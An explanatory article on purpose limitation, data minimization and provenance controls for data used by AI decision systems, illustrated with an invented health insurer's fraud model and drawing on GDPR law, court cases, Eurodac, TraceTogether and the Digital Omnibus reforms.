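# Purpose limits and provenance controls for data used by AI decision systems

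## What these controls are and what they are meant to prevent

Purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, bars an organization that collects data for a stated purpose from later using it for an incompatible one. A hospital that records a patient's address to send appointment letters may not sell the address to a furniture shop. Many national privacy laws contain some version of the rule, usually alongside data minimization, which limits the organization to collecting, sharing and keeping only the data it needs for the stated purpose. Two kinds of record support these rules. Provenance covers where data came from, who collected it and on what terms, and lineage covers what people did with it afterwards.

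The rules predate AI decision systems, which are now the hardest case for them. An AI decision system is software that uses a trained model to score, rank, flag or locate people or things so that someone can act on the result. Building one takes many records, and the cheapest are usually those that somebody already holds for another reason. A secondary use is any use of data, or of a model trained on it, beyond the original one. Function creep is the gradual spread of a dataset or system to uses beyond those its owners first announced.

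The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from what was then the European Union's advisory body on data protection, gives reasons both to limit secondary use and to allow it. People who hand over data usually have some expectation about how it will be used, and there is value in honoring that expectation. But data that an organization already holds may also be useful for something nobody thought of at the start. The purpose limitation principle is a compromise between these interests, so it forbids uses incompatible with the original purpose but leaves room for other new uses.

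### An example, and the path of data

Suppose a public health insurer has 1,000,000 members. To pay doctors' bills, it keeps claims records showing who had treatment, from whom, when, for what and at what cost. The insurer gives these records to a fraud unit that looks for bills for treatment that never took place. The unit trains a model that ranks members so that investigators know whom to investigate first. Some time later, a police force asks the insurer for the records, and later still for the model.

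The insurer is invented, but there is a similar real dispute over the records of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Everyone in the story may be acting in good faith. Fraud costs the members money, and the police may be looking for serious criminals. Still, a member who told a doctor about a drinking problem so that the insurer would pay for treatment may end up in a police database without anyone having asked the member about it.

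The data passes through five stages on the way, and different controls act at each.

| Stage | In the example | Controls that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The insurer records claims in order to pay them | The insurer states its purpose; data minimization limits the fields it asks for; the provenance record begins |
| Sharing | The insurer sends records to the fraud unit, and perhaps later to the police | Purpose limitation governs whether the transfer may happen; a sharing agreement, a written arrangement between the two bodies, sets the conditions; data minimization cuts rows and columns |
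| Combination | The fraud unit joins the claims to other data, such as address or company registers | Purpose limitation follows each source into the merged table; lineage records the join |
| Training | The unit fits its model to the merged table | Purpose limitation governs whether training is an allowed use; lineage ties the model to its data |
| Decision | An investigator opens a file on a member near the top of the list | Limits on the use of the model apply; logs show who looked up whom |

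Data does not always move through the stages in order. When the police ask for the records, the data goes back to the sharing stage with a new recipient. If they ask for the model instead, they enter the process after training and never handle the claims. How early a control acts also matters. The fraud unit cannot train on diagnosis codes if the insurer never sends them, but once it has, removing them means changing or rebuilding the model.

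### What the terms cover, and what they leave to others

Data minimization depends on purpose limitation, because data can be judged necessary only in relation to a purpose. The Article 29 Working Party calls a specified purpose a prerequisite for judging whether data is adequate, relevant or proportionate, and for deciding how long to keep it. To pay a claim, the insurer needs the treatment, the price and the member's identity. To spot a clinic that bills for forty hours of work in a day, the fraud unit needs dates and the clinic's identity, but it can probably do without members' names until it finds a suspicious clinic.

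Provenance and lineage supply the facts needed to apply a rule, or to show later that somebody broke it, but they don't forbid anything themselves. Usage of the two words varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats lineage as one part of a wider notion of provenance that also includes ownership, rights and legal authority. The distinction is useful because an organization can easily have one without the other. The fraud unit's database may log every join and every derived table but have no record of what the insurer told its members when it collected the claims. The police may know that their file came from the insurer but not that the fraud unit had already dropped every member under eighteen.

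Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), known as the GDPR, lists accuracy separately from purpose limitation and data minimization. It also lists security and confidentiality separately, as a single principle. An organization can satisfy either of these related protections and still misuse the data.

Security keeps out people who have no business in the system. It does nothing about a fraud analyst with a valid password who exports the claims table for the police. Confidentiality concerns who may know a thing, whereas purpose limitation concerns what they may do with it: the analyst may be fully entitled to read a member's prescriptions when checking a bill, and not entitled to train a model on them. Accuracy is different again. Every line in the claims records could be correct and the police could still have no right to them. (Accuracy is also relative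 to use. A billing code that is good enough for paying a clinic may be a poor guide to whether the patient really has the disease.)

People most often confuse purpose limitation with consent. Consent is a person's agreement, and many organizations collect data without it. For example, members of a public insurance scheme may have had no choice about joining. The insurer must still keep to the purpose for which it collected their data, because purpose limitation binds whoever holds the data, whether or not the people in it agreed. Getting consent is, however, one way an organization can later become free to use the data for a new purpose.

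### From fair information practices to Article 5

The American starting point for these controls is a 1973 report from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. By its own account, most of the advisory committee behind it probably felt no great urgency about computerized records at first, but testimony from more than 100 witnesses changed their minds. The committee proposed a "Code of Fair Information Practice" based on five principles. One was an early form of purpose limitation, under which a person must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without his consent. The committee was particularly worried that the Social Security number would let someone combine fragments from many systems into dossiers. It added that this was harder to do than most laymen realized, though it has since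 become easier.

The same document describes a forerunner of the fraud unit. In his foreword, Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that his department was trying to remove ineligible recipients and overpayments from the welfare rolls, and that this work could mean more centralized records on individuals. He called this "a double-edged sword." According to the *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, the HEW report was among the more significant influences on that statute. The report also had an effect well beyond the United States. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, finds that such practices are the underlying policy for many national privacy laws, and that countries have agreed on them as core practices since the late 1970s.

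In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first internationally agreed privacy principles. The OECD (2013) kept the basic principles when it revised its guidelines. An organization should specify its purposes by the time it collects data, and its later uses should keep to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them. Any other use requires either the person's consent or "the authority of law." The HEW committee's principle allows other uses only with consent, which gives the individual a veto. The OECD's wording lets a legislature remove that veto, and a police force asking for health records may well have a statute that authorizes the request.

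European governments had also allowed themselves to use data for new purposes. The Article 29 Working Party traces the purpose limitation principle in Europe to two resolutions of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. The 1973 resolution, on private data banks, barred using data for other purposes without "appropriate authorisation." The 1974 resolution, on public data banks, let an authority change the purpose if a law explicitly permitted it, a competent authority granted an exception, or the data bank's own rules were amended. The Council's Convention 108, a treaty opened for signature in 1981, introduced the idea of incompatible use. A 1995 EU directive adopted it, and Article 5 of the GDPR retains it by requiring organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a manner incompatible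 with them. A separate legal test determines whether a use is compatible.

The EU is revising the GDPR, but the changes are not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that the text would let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest." It also reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

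### Why AI strains the idea

Article 5 assumes that the controller, which in European law is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, knows at the time of collection what the data is for. In machine learning, a developer often feeds in records, lets the software find patterns that predict an outcome, and only then learns what the patterns are or what else they might be good for. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, see a structural tension between the law's requirement to fix the purpose in advance and the fact that nobody can fully determine the results in advance. They also doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose at all. They make a legal argument and present no measurements. The problem is not wholly new, since the OECD remarked in 2013 that organizations increasingly used personal data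 in ways they had not anticipated when they collected it, but models make such uses easier to find.

In the example, the fraud unit's model might learn to rank highly any member who sees many doctors in a short time. That pattern fits someone lending out an insurance card, but also someone addicted to painkillers or someone with a rare, undiagnosed illness. The unit wanted to find only the people lending out their cards, but a police drugs squad could use the same list to look for people addicted to painkillers.

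A model can also infer facts that nobody collected. Data minimization applies to individual fields, so the insurer may remove the diagnosis column before sharing any data, but prescriptions and appointment dates will often still reveal the diagnosis. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings to a university hospital, whose researchers train a model to predict depression or anxiety from speech. An insurance company then obtains the model and uses it on people who call its telephone hotline. Those callers disclosed no diagnosis and contributed nothing to the training data. Purpose limitation currently protects the patients whose recordings trained the model, but the people harmed in this case are the callers. European law does apply when the company scores a caller, but Mühlhoff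 and Ruschemeier point out that an applicant who refuses consent will in practice not get the insurance.

The third difficulty is that a trained model can be shared without the data it was trained on. The model is a file of numbers, so the fraud unit could send it to the police without disclosing any claims. In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's case, the recordings and the model are both anonymous, so the GDPR does not stop the hospital from passing the model on. That conclusion depends on no one being able to recover patients' data from the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that the danger to outsiders is the same either way, and they want limits on what a model may be used for that apply whether or not it contains personal data. In the police example, the model is of little use without claims records, because it ranks people by their claims. If the police got the records first, they could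 rank all million members, and they could do the same with any similar records they obtained elsewhere.

### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about secondary use tend to run together three questions:

1. Does a rule forbid the new use?
2. Would anyone notice it?
3. Does anything follow if they do?

When the police ask the insurer for its records or its model, the argument will mostly be about whether the law allows the transfer. The law may treat the records and the model differently, and a new statute could change the answer. If the transfer is legal, even a flawless log will not prevent the police from searching the data many times, because each search will be permitted.

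Detecting misuse depends on what records are kept and who reads them. If an analyst copies the insurer's claims table onto a memory stick for a friend in the police, the law has clearly been broken, but the insurer may well not notice. Misuse is even harder to detect after a proper transfer, because the insurer cannot see what happens on a police server unless the police have agreed to show it.

Article 5 makes the controller responsible for complying and for being able to demonstrate compliance. If the controller fails, a regulator still has to open a case, or a court has to order the police to delete what they hold, which can take years. By then the force may have copied the model to other agencies, and officers may have questioned the people at the top of the list.

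## Stating a purpose precisely enough to rule something out

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a purpose to be "specified, explicit and legitimate." These three conditions come from the 1995 directive, and the Article 29 Working Party explained each in its 2013 opinion.

A controller must define a purpose in enough detail for someone else to tell which kinds of processing it includes and excludes. The Working Party listed four phrases that are usually too vague on their own: "improving users' experience," "marketing purposes," "IT-security purposes" and "future research." The detail needed depends on the setting. A boutique that posts a paper catalogue to its 200 customers can simply tell them it does so. A retailer that sells across Europe and personalizes its offers must explain how it profiles customers, including the criteria it uses. A longer statement isn't always better, since lawyers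 may fill it with disclaimers.

The controller must make the purpose explicit enough that its staff, its contractors, the regulator and the people the data describes all understand it in the same way. Context is sometimes enough. Someone who applies for a job knows why the employer wants a CV, but not that the employer may keep it for later vacancies. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), prescribes no particular form. According to its guidance *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, revised in March 2026, an organization that lists its purposes in its internal records and its privacy notice has probably done enough.

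The Working Party read "legitimate" to mean that a purpose must have one of the legal grounds the GDPR lists, such as consent, and also comply with the rest of the law, including employment, consumer and discrimination law. It gave the example of a shop that uses personalized coupons to charge customers different prices by ethnicity, and tells them only that it may use loyalty card data for marketing. Regulators define the word differently. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation paper from 2024, describes a legitimate purpose as one that has a lawful basis and doesn't breach other laws, such as intellectual property or contract law. The French regulator, the CNIL, describes it as one compatible with the organization's tasks. Under that definition, a health insurer would have to consider whether catching drug offenders is one of its tasks.

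### A working test

A useful test of a purpose statement is whether its writer can name a use it forbids that a colleague or an outside body might really ask for. If the writer cannot, the statement limits nothing in practice. Almost any statement rules out uses that nobody is likely to propose. For example, "Managing the health insurance scheme" rules out selling members' addresses to a furniture shop.

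A statement that passes this test can still be unlawful, because a precise purpose may be illegitimate. Data can also be used lawfully outside the statement if the new use is compatible with the stated purpose, or if consent or a statute allows it. In the example below, a statement "blocks" a request if the insurer cannot approve the request based on the statement alone.

### Three statements for the insurer

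Suppose the public health insurer has collected its claims records and then receives four requests:

1. The fraud unit wants to train a model that flags clinics with implausible billing.
2. The fraud unit wants to train a model that ranks members for investigation.
3. The finance department wants to predict which members will cost most next year.
4. A police force wants the records so that it can look for people addicted to painkillers.

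What the insurer can do depends on what it told members when it collected the data.

| Statement | Wording | Requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "We use members' information to run the scheme, protect its integrity and for related purposes." | None for certain |
| Fraud | "We use claims records to pay claims and to detect fraud against the scheme." | Cost prediction; police search |
| Clinics only | "We use claims records to pay claims. We also use the dates, billing codes and clinic names in them to train and run a model that flags clinics for our own staff to check. We do not use the records or the model to rank members or predict their costs, and we give neither to anyone else for other purposes." | Member ranking; cost prediction; police search |

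The police could argue that the vague statement covers them, even though they do not run the scheme, because people who obtain painkillers dishonestly threaten its integrity. The phrase "related purposes" would support that argument.

The fraud statement is better, but the police could still describe their search as a hunt for patients who deceive doctors at the scheme's expense. Nothing in it indicates to members that a model will rank them, either. The Working Party gave the example of an imaginary bank whose terms used similar wording, saying it would use clients' data to prevent fraud and abuse of the financial system. It found this too general to be a useful specification, but accepted "providing the financial services requested" as clear enough for most clients.

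The clinics-only statement blocks three of the four requests, but it also rules out an obvious way for the insurer to find any members who are lending each other their insurance cards. The insurer may decide that it wants to rank members after all, in which case it should tell them before it collects the data. Legislation can override even a strict statement. The ICO lists detecting crime among the reuses that UK law treats as compatible with the original purpose, so a British insurer might be free to help the police, although that rule would not oblige it to.

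### Purpose, intended purpose and task description

AI system documentation and supplier contracts can also contain something that looks like a purpose statement. Under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that developed the system. The intended purpose helps determine whether the Act treats the system as high-risk. A contract may describe the task a supplier is to carry out for a client.

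Under the GDPR, the controller sets the purpose for which data is processed. Suppose the insurer buys its model from a software firm that describes it in the instructions as a tool for flagging unusual billing by clinics. That is the system's intended purpose, but it does not determine whether the insurer may feed members' claims into it. Conversely, the insurer may have told its members that it would rank them for investigation, and then do so with a system whose provider intended it only for checking clinics.

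The contract might tell the firm to "train and maintain a scoring model on the client's data." If the firm also uses the claims to improve a product it sells to other insurers, it is pursuing its own aim. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a contract does not necessarily determine who is the controller. The firm would need its own purpose for the extra use, whatever the contract called it.

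### Is "training an AI model" a purpose?

Funta and Kohlenz doubt that machine learning is specific enough to be a purpose, and note that technical writers often treat it as a neutral method. A purpose should let people foresee the nature and extent of the processing. "Training an AI model" excludes some uses of the data. For example, an analyst who holds claims data only for training may not look up a neighbor's prescriptions. But it doesn't specify what the model is for, so it excludes no use of the finished model. Funta and Kohlenz also treat training, validation (checking the model's performance) and application as legally distinct stages, each of which may involve a change of purpose.

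According to the CNIL, if a developer already knows what a system will do in operation, that use determines the purpose of development. For example, an organization might collect photographs of passengers on trains to train a system that measures crowding. If the use is open, as with a general-purpose model, the developer must state the type of system and its reasonably foreseeable capabilities. The CNIL would accept the purpose of developing a large language model that can answer questions, analyze sentiment, and write, translate and classify text. It would reject "development of a generative AI model," which lists no capabilities. For scientific research, it accepts a less precise purpose at the start, with more detail to follow as the project goes on.

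The accepted description of a language model rules out fairly little under the working test. It would stop the developer from using the same dataset to build a face recognition system. But it would hardly restrict what customers do with the language model, because classifying text covers an employer sorting job applications as well as a shop sorting complaints. The CNIL also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions that the design excludes and, as far as possible, the conditions of use. Exclusions and conditions of use are most likely to rule something out, but the CNIL recommends them only as good practice.

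The recommendations in CNIL's *AI system development* cover design, dataset creation and training, but not deployment. Developers often build a system straight into its final use or adapt an existing model, which blurs the line between development and deployment. The regulator acknowledged this in its *Summary of contributions* (2024) but kept the division, partly because building a model from scratch involves the most data.

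The ICO treats collecting web data, developing a generative model and developing an application from that model as separate purposes, and expects an organization that does more than one to document each. Otherwise, the organization cannot show which data each stage needs. The ICO warns that developers who rely on a purpose as broad as developing a generative AI model will struggle to explain what it covers. It concedes that purposes are harder to define early in development, but still expects developers to consider what deployments could result and what functions the model will have.

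One objection is that nobody can write a binding purpose before a model's uses are known. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) records versions of this objection from opposite sides. Developers said that open-ended later uses made it hard to be explicit during development, and they wanted a broad reading of the rule on reusing data. Some civil society groups thought an explicit and specific purpose was impossible at the training stage. Financial firms that use other companies' models worried instead that a purpose fixed during development would restrict what they could do with the model later. The ICO kept its position. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of a sufficiently specific training purpose, but the ICO said only that it would consider providing them.

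The objection is strong for general-purpose models but much weaker for most AI decision systems, which somebody builds with a use in mind. The insurer knows that it wants to find false bills. Even the developer of a general-purpose language model, who cannot foresee every use, can still rule one out, for example by promising not to offer the model for inferring illnesses from private messages. Whether that promise binds a company that later obtains the model is a separate problem, which concerns limits on models rather than on data.

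More recent British guidance does not seem to address the question directly. In October 2026 the ICO set out expectations for developers of generative AI and, on the same day, announced changes to data practices at ten AI developers (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists the five topics covered by the expectations: transparency, lawful basis, individual rights, personal data in models, and specially protected data such as health records. Purpose limitation is not a separate topic. The ICO is also legally required to produce a code of practice on AI, but the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to a law firm's analysis (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*).

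### How vagueness shows itself in practice

The easiest sign of a vague purpose to spot is a list that ends in "and related purposes." Such a list rules nothing out, because the controller decides what is related. One remedy is to delete the phrase and see who objects. Anyone who does probably has a use in mind, which the notice can then name. The Working Party accepted broad headings in themselves. Processing a benefit claim can reasonably cover verifying the applicant's identity, assessing eligibility and checking other agencies' records. The Working Party objected to controllers using one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely connected with it.

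Another sign is a notice that changes after the new use has begun. The ICO requires organizations to update their privacy information, and to tell people, before they reuse data for a new purpose. If the insurer trained its model in March and added "fraud analytics" to its notice in June, the dates show that it updated the notice too late, provided someone has kept the earlier version. The new notice also doesn't change the purpose for which the insurer collected its older records, so the insurer must still justify using them for the new one.

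Vagueness is harder to see when one purpose covers many datasets. The insurer might write "administration of the scheme" beside its claims, its call recordings and its members' bank details. Each entry looks complete, but the phrase doesn't explain why a given department needs a given dataset, so it cannot guide data minimization. Funta and Kohlenz cite research on industrial and commercial companies that increasingly reuse data across departments, often without first setting a clear limit.

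European law still does not let the controller do as it likes. The Working Party held that when a stated purpose is missing, inconsistent or misleading, the actual purpose must be reconstructed from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect, even if the notice was carefully drafted. But a regulator or court usually does this after the processing has begun, when the insurer may already have trained its model.

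## Deciding whether a new use is allowed

Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a controller deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one must consider five factors: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. The list is not exhaustive, and the controller decides how much weight to give each factor. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* notes that little guidance beyond the factors has appeared since the GDPR.

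### The five factors, applied to two requests

Suppose the insurer chose the fraud statement, which covers paying claims and detecting fraud against the scheme. A researcher at a university hospital then asks for five years of painkiller prescription records without names, to study which prescribing patterns come before addiction. A police force asks for the name and address of every member who got painkillers from more than three doctors in a year, because some of these members may be selling the pills. Assume for now that no statute covers either request and that research gets no special treatment.

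The link between purposes depends on how close they are in substance, according to Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide to the test. Checking claims for double billing follows naturally from paying them, while research on addiction is more remote. The police can point to the word "fraud," but a member who sells pills that a doctor properly prescribed and the insurer properly paid for has not defrauded the scheme. Both the research request and the police request are therefore weak on this factor.

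Context covers the relationship between the controller and the people in the data. Recital 50 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, adds what those people can reasonably expect because of that relationship. An insurer's members may have been required to join, and they spoke to their doctors in confidence. Few would expect a police search of their records, and many would not expect the research either, though they would probably mind it less. Expectations are an awkward basis for a rule because they change with practice. If insurers routinely gave records to the police and said so, members would come to expect it, and this factor would protect them less.

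The nature of the data counts against both requests about equally, because both concern prescriptions and Article 9 gives health data special protection. Even if the insurer's purpose is compatible, it also needs one of the exceptions to that article's general ban on processing health data.

The two uses have very different consequences. The researcher will publish averages, and members should notice nothing unless the file leaks or someone works out who is in it. The police want to act on individuals. If 5,000 of the million members match the search and 100 of them are selling pills, the police receive the names of 4,900 people who are not selling pills, including cancer patients who see several specialists. Other members may hear about it and become less frank with their doctors. Helbing's guide says the test gets stricter as the consequences get more serious.

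Safeguards are the factor that the parties can most easily change. The GDPR mentions encryption and pseudonymization (replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere). The researcher can work with codes, and with months instead of exact dates. The police can't, because they need to identify people, but they could ask for less data, such as the records of one clinic.

The insurer could probably justify the research but probably not the bulk police search. A request about one named suspect is different because, under Recital 50, a controller may have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. Health records are often subject to such a duty.

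### What the Court of Justice added in Digi

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted the test in 2022 in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied subscribers' data into a test database in April 2018 while dealing with a technical fault. It should have deleted the copy after the tests. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, Digi admitted that it had forgotten about the database until it learned of a cyberattack, and the data stayed online until September 2019. The Hungarian regulator found against Digi. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

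According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles*, the Court of Justice held that purpose limitation allows a controller to copy data into a second database to find and correct errors, provided the copying is compatible with the original purpose. The court said the five factors reflect the need for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes, and keep later uses within people's legitimate expectations. Correcting errors in the subscriber database had such a link, since the errors could disrupt the service that subscribers were paying for. But keeping the copy after the tests violated storage limitation, the GDPR's rule against keeping identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires.

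The 2022 case note *The CJEU Delves into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* stresses the expectation of a concrete link. Bird & Bird interpret the case more loosely, suggesting that meeting even one factor may be enough. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 6(4), which requires the controller to take all five factors into account.

*Digi* would support letting a fraud unit copy some claims to find out why its software keeps crashing, provided the unit deletes the copies afterwards. It gives much less support to training a new model on the claims, because the insurer can pay its members' bills without that model.

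### Ways around the test

A controller can skip the five factors if people consent to the new use. The insurer could write to its million members, but those who reply may differ from those who don't, which would bias the researcher's study. The police would undermine their investigation by asking suspects for permission.

A law can also authorize the new use if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the public interests listed in the GDPR, such as public security or the investigation of crime. Bird & Bird's *Lawfulness of processing and further processing* treats consent and such laws as alternatives to weighing the factors. However, a legal power is not always enough. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* discusses a Swedish civil dispute in which one side wanted the other to produce a staff register kept for tax control.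 The Court of Justice treated this as a change of purpose, so the Swedish court had to consider whether disclosure was necessary and proportionate.

Article 5 presumes that further processing for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest is not incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies suitable safeguards. The hospital researcher can rely on this presumption. The insurer's fraud unit would find it harder to call its work statistics, because Recital 162 describes statistical results as aggregate data that nobody uses to support decisions about a particular person. Fitting a model to a million members may resemble statistics, but using it to choose which member to investigate supports a decision about a particular person.

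The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. A health insurer could tell the police how many members in each district saw more than three doctors for painkillers. That might help them plan a prevention campaign but not find any individual. Individual patient records are much harder to anonymize, because a few treatment dates may be enough to single someone out.

The researcher can rely on the presumption and the police can often rely on a statute, so the insurer may never weigh the five factors for either. The factors matter most for uses that have neither, such as the finance department's plan to predict which members will cost the most.

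### Changing the purpose by law: Eurodac and TraceTogether

Eurodac is an EU fingerprint database that opened in 2003. Its founding regulation allowed governments to use the central database only to work out which country was responsible for an asylum claim. A new regulation, adopted in 2013, has allowed police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, to search Eurodac since July 2015 for matches with prints from their investigations.

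The legislature let the police search Eurodac only in a specific case involving terrorism or another serious crime. The police must first try other fingerprint databases, and a separate authority must check the request. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in 2012 that the Commission had not shown the need for police access, and that already having the data did not justify using it for another purpose. The conditions also don't change whose fingerprints are in the database. Asylum seekers had to give theirs, so the police can now identify them more easily than residents who never had to. In 2024 the EU widened Eurodac again, adding facial images and children from the age of six.

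Singapore's government launched the contact-tracing app TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones running it recorded which other phones had been nearby. In June 2020 the responsible minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said publicly that the data was purely for contact tracing. In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which gives them general powers to demand evidence. Balakrishnan said he had not had the code in mind when he made the promise. The police had already used the power to obtain TraceTogether data in a murder investigation.

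Parliament responded in February 2021 with a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law allowed fewer uses than the existing power but more than the promise had. The promise was a good purpose statement in that it clearly ruled out police use, but a minister's assurance could not override a statute. Before making a similar promise, a controller should find out which laws could force it to hand over the data.

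### The American counterpart: routine use

The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent. One exception is for a "routine use," which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must describe each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow 30 days for comments. Unlike Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the Act does not list factors for judging compatibility, so agencies and courts have had to decide what "compatible" means.

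A federal appeals court read "compatible" fairly strictly in *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989). Navy investigators had sent a file on a Marine Corps reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The court required a concrete relationship between the reason for gathering the information and the reason for disclosing it, much as the Court of Justice later did in *Digi*. Another appeals court read the word more loosely in a 1993 dispute over whether the Postal Service should give a union information about employees. It said that "compatible" ordinarily means only that two things can coexist without conflict. A police search of claims records would easily meet that standard, because it doesn't stop the insurer from paying doctors. However, the 1993 case concerned collective bargaining, which limits how far its reasoning applies to other disclosures.

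Agencies have also drafted routine uses broadly. A common clause lets an agency refer a record to police or prosecutors if it indicates a possible violation of the law. The agency that wants to share the data writes the notice and can publish another one later. Other exceptions involve no compatibility test. Staff within an agency may see records they need for their duties, and the head of a law enforcement agency may request records in writing by specifying which ones the agency wants and for what investigation.

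### Training on data the controller already holds

A controller needs a legal ground for processing data as well as a compatible purpose, and disputes about AI training are often about that ground. Companies that train models without asking for consent usually rely on "legitimate interest," which requires them to weigh their interest against the rights of the people whose data they use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepted in a 2024 opinion that this ground can cover AI development in some cases.

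The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia had applied for the injunction after Meta announced its plan. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that would intrude less. It gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. This was a summary assessment in urgent proceedings, made days before the training was due to start, so it is weaker authority than a judgment after a full trial.

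The decision would not help the insurer much, because claims records are not public and members cannot switch them to private. The GDPR also bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks, so a public insurer would normally need a statute that assigns it the task it wants the model for.

### The British list

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A to the British version of the GDPR. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 8A GDPR Purpose limitation* shows that the article keeps most of the European factors, although the third now concerns the nature of the processing instead of the nature of the data. The larger change is in the article's next paragraph, which treats certain new purposes as compatible without weighing the factors (UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

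The list includes research and statistics, uses the person has consented to, and public interests such as responding to emergencies, protecting vulnerable people, collecting tax and investigating crime. The government can add to these public interests by regulation. The Act makes most of these routes harder to use if the controller originally collected the data on the basis of consent.

For a British insurer, the answer to the police request would depend on whether the disclosure was necessary for detecting crime. A search that produces 4,900 irrelevant names might still fail that test. But the insurer would no longer have to consider separately what its members expected, which would give it more certainty and deprive members of an argument they might have won.

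### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. A separate bill on the AI Act has moved faster. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval in June.

The Council, which represents the member states, struggled to agree on the GDPR changes. A June draft lacked enough support to go before the member states' ambassadors (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). The Council settled its position on October 21, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament has a position too, and the February date for that looks doubtful. In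 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data might not count as personal for an organization that cannot itself identify anyone. The GDPR, including its purpose limitation rule, might then not have applied to the hospital researcher, who holds coded prescriptions without the key. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymization.

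The Commission's bill would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time and automatically treat further processing for research as compatible with the original purpose, as William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains. The GDPR already presumes that research is compatible, so the practical effect depends largely on who counts as a researcher. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the data protection authorities support a single definition but want it to be more precise.

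The Council removed the definition from its first draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Under the preamble to the Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), controllers would not need to apply the Article 6(4) test to research, but they would have to justify calling the work research case by case, based on its objective characteristics. Research should be independent and add to society's general knowledge, though it may also serve commercial ends. A software firm that wanted to use the insurer's claims to improve its own product would have some difficulty meeting that description.

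**AI training.** The Commission proposed an article stating that controllers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Council's version keeps this, and Rudl reports that people would retain a right to object. The assessment in noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, is much harsher. It argues that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful automatically, even for posts that people wrote decades ago, and that the safeguards in the article only repeat existing duties. (noyb also writes that Germany backed the change. Germany may have supported the AI article and still voted against the whole package.)

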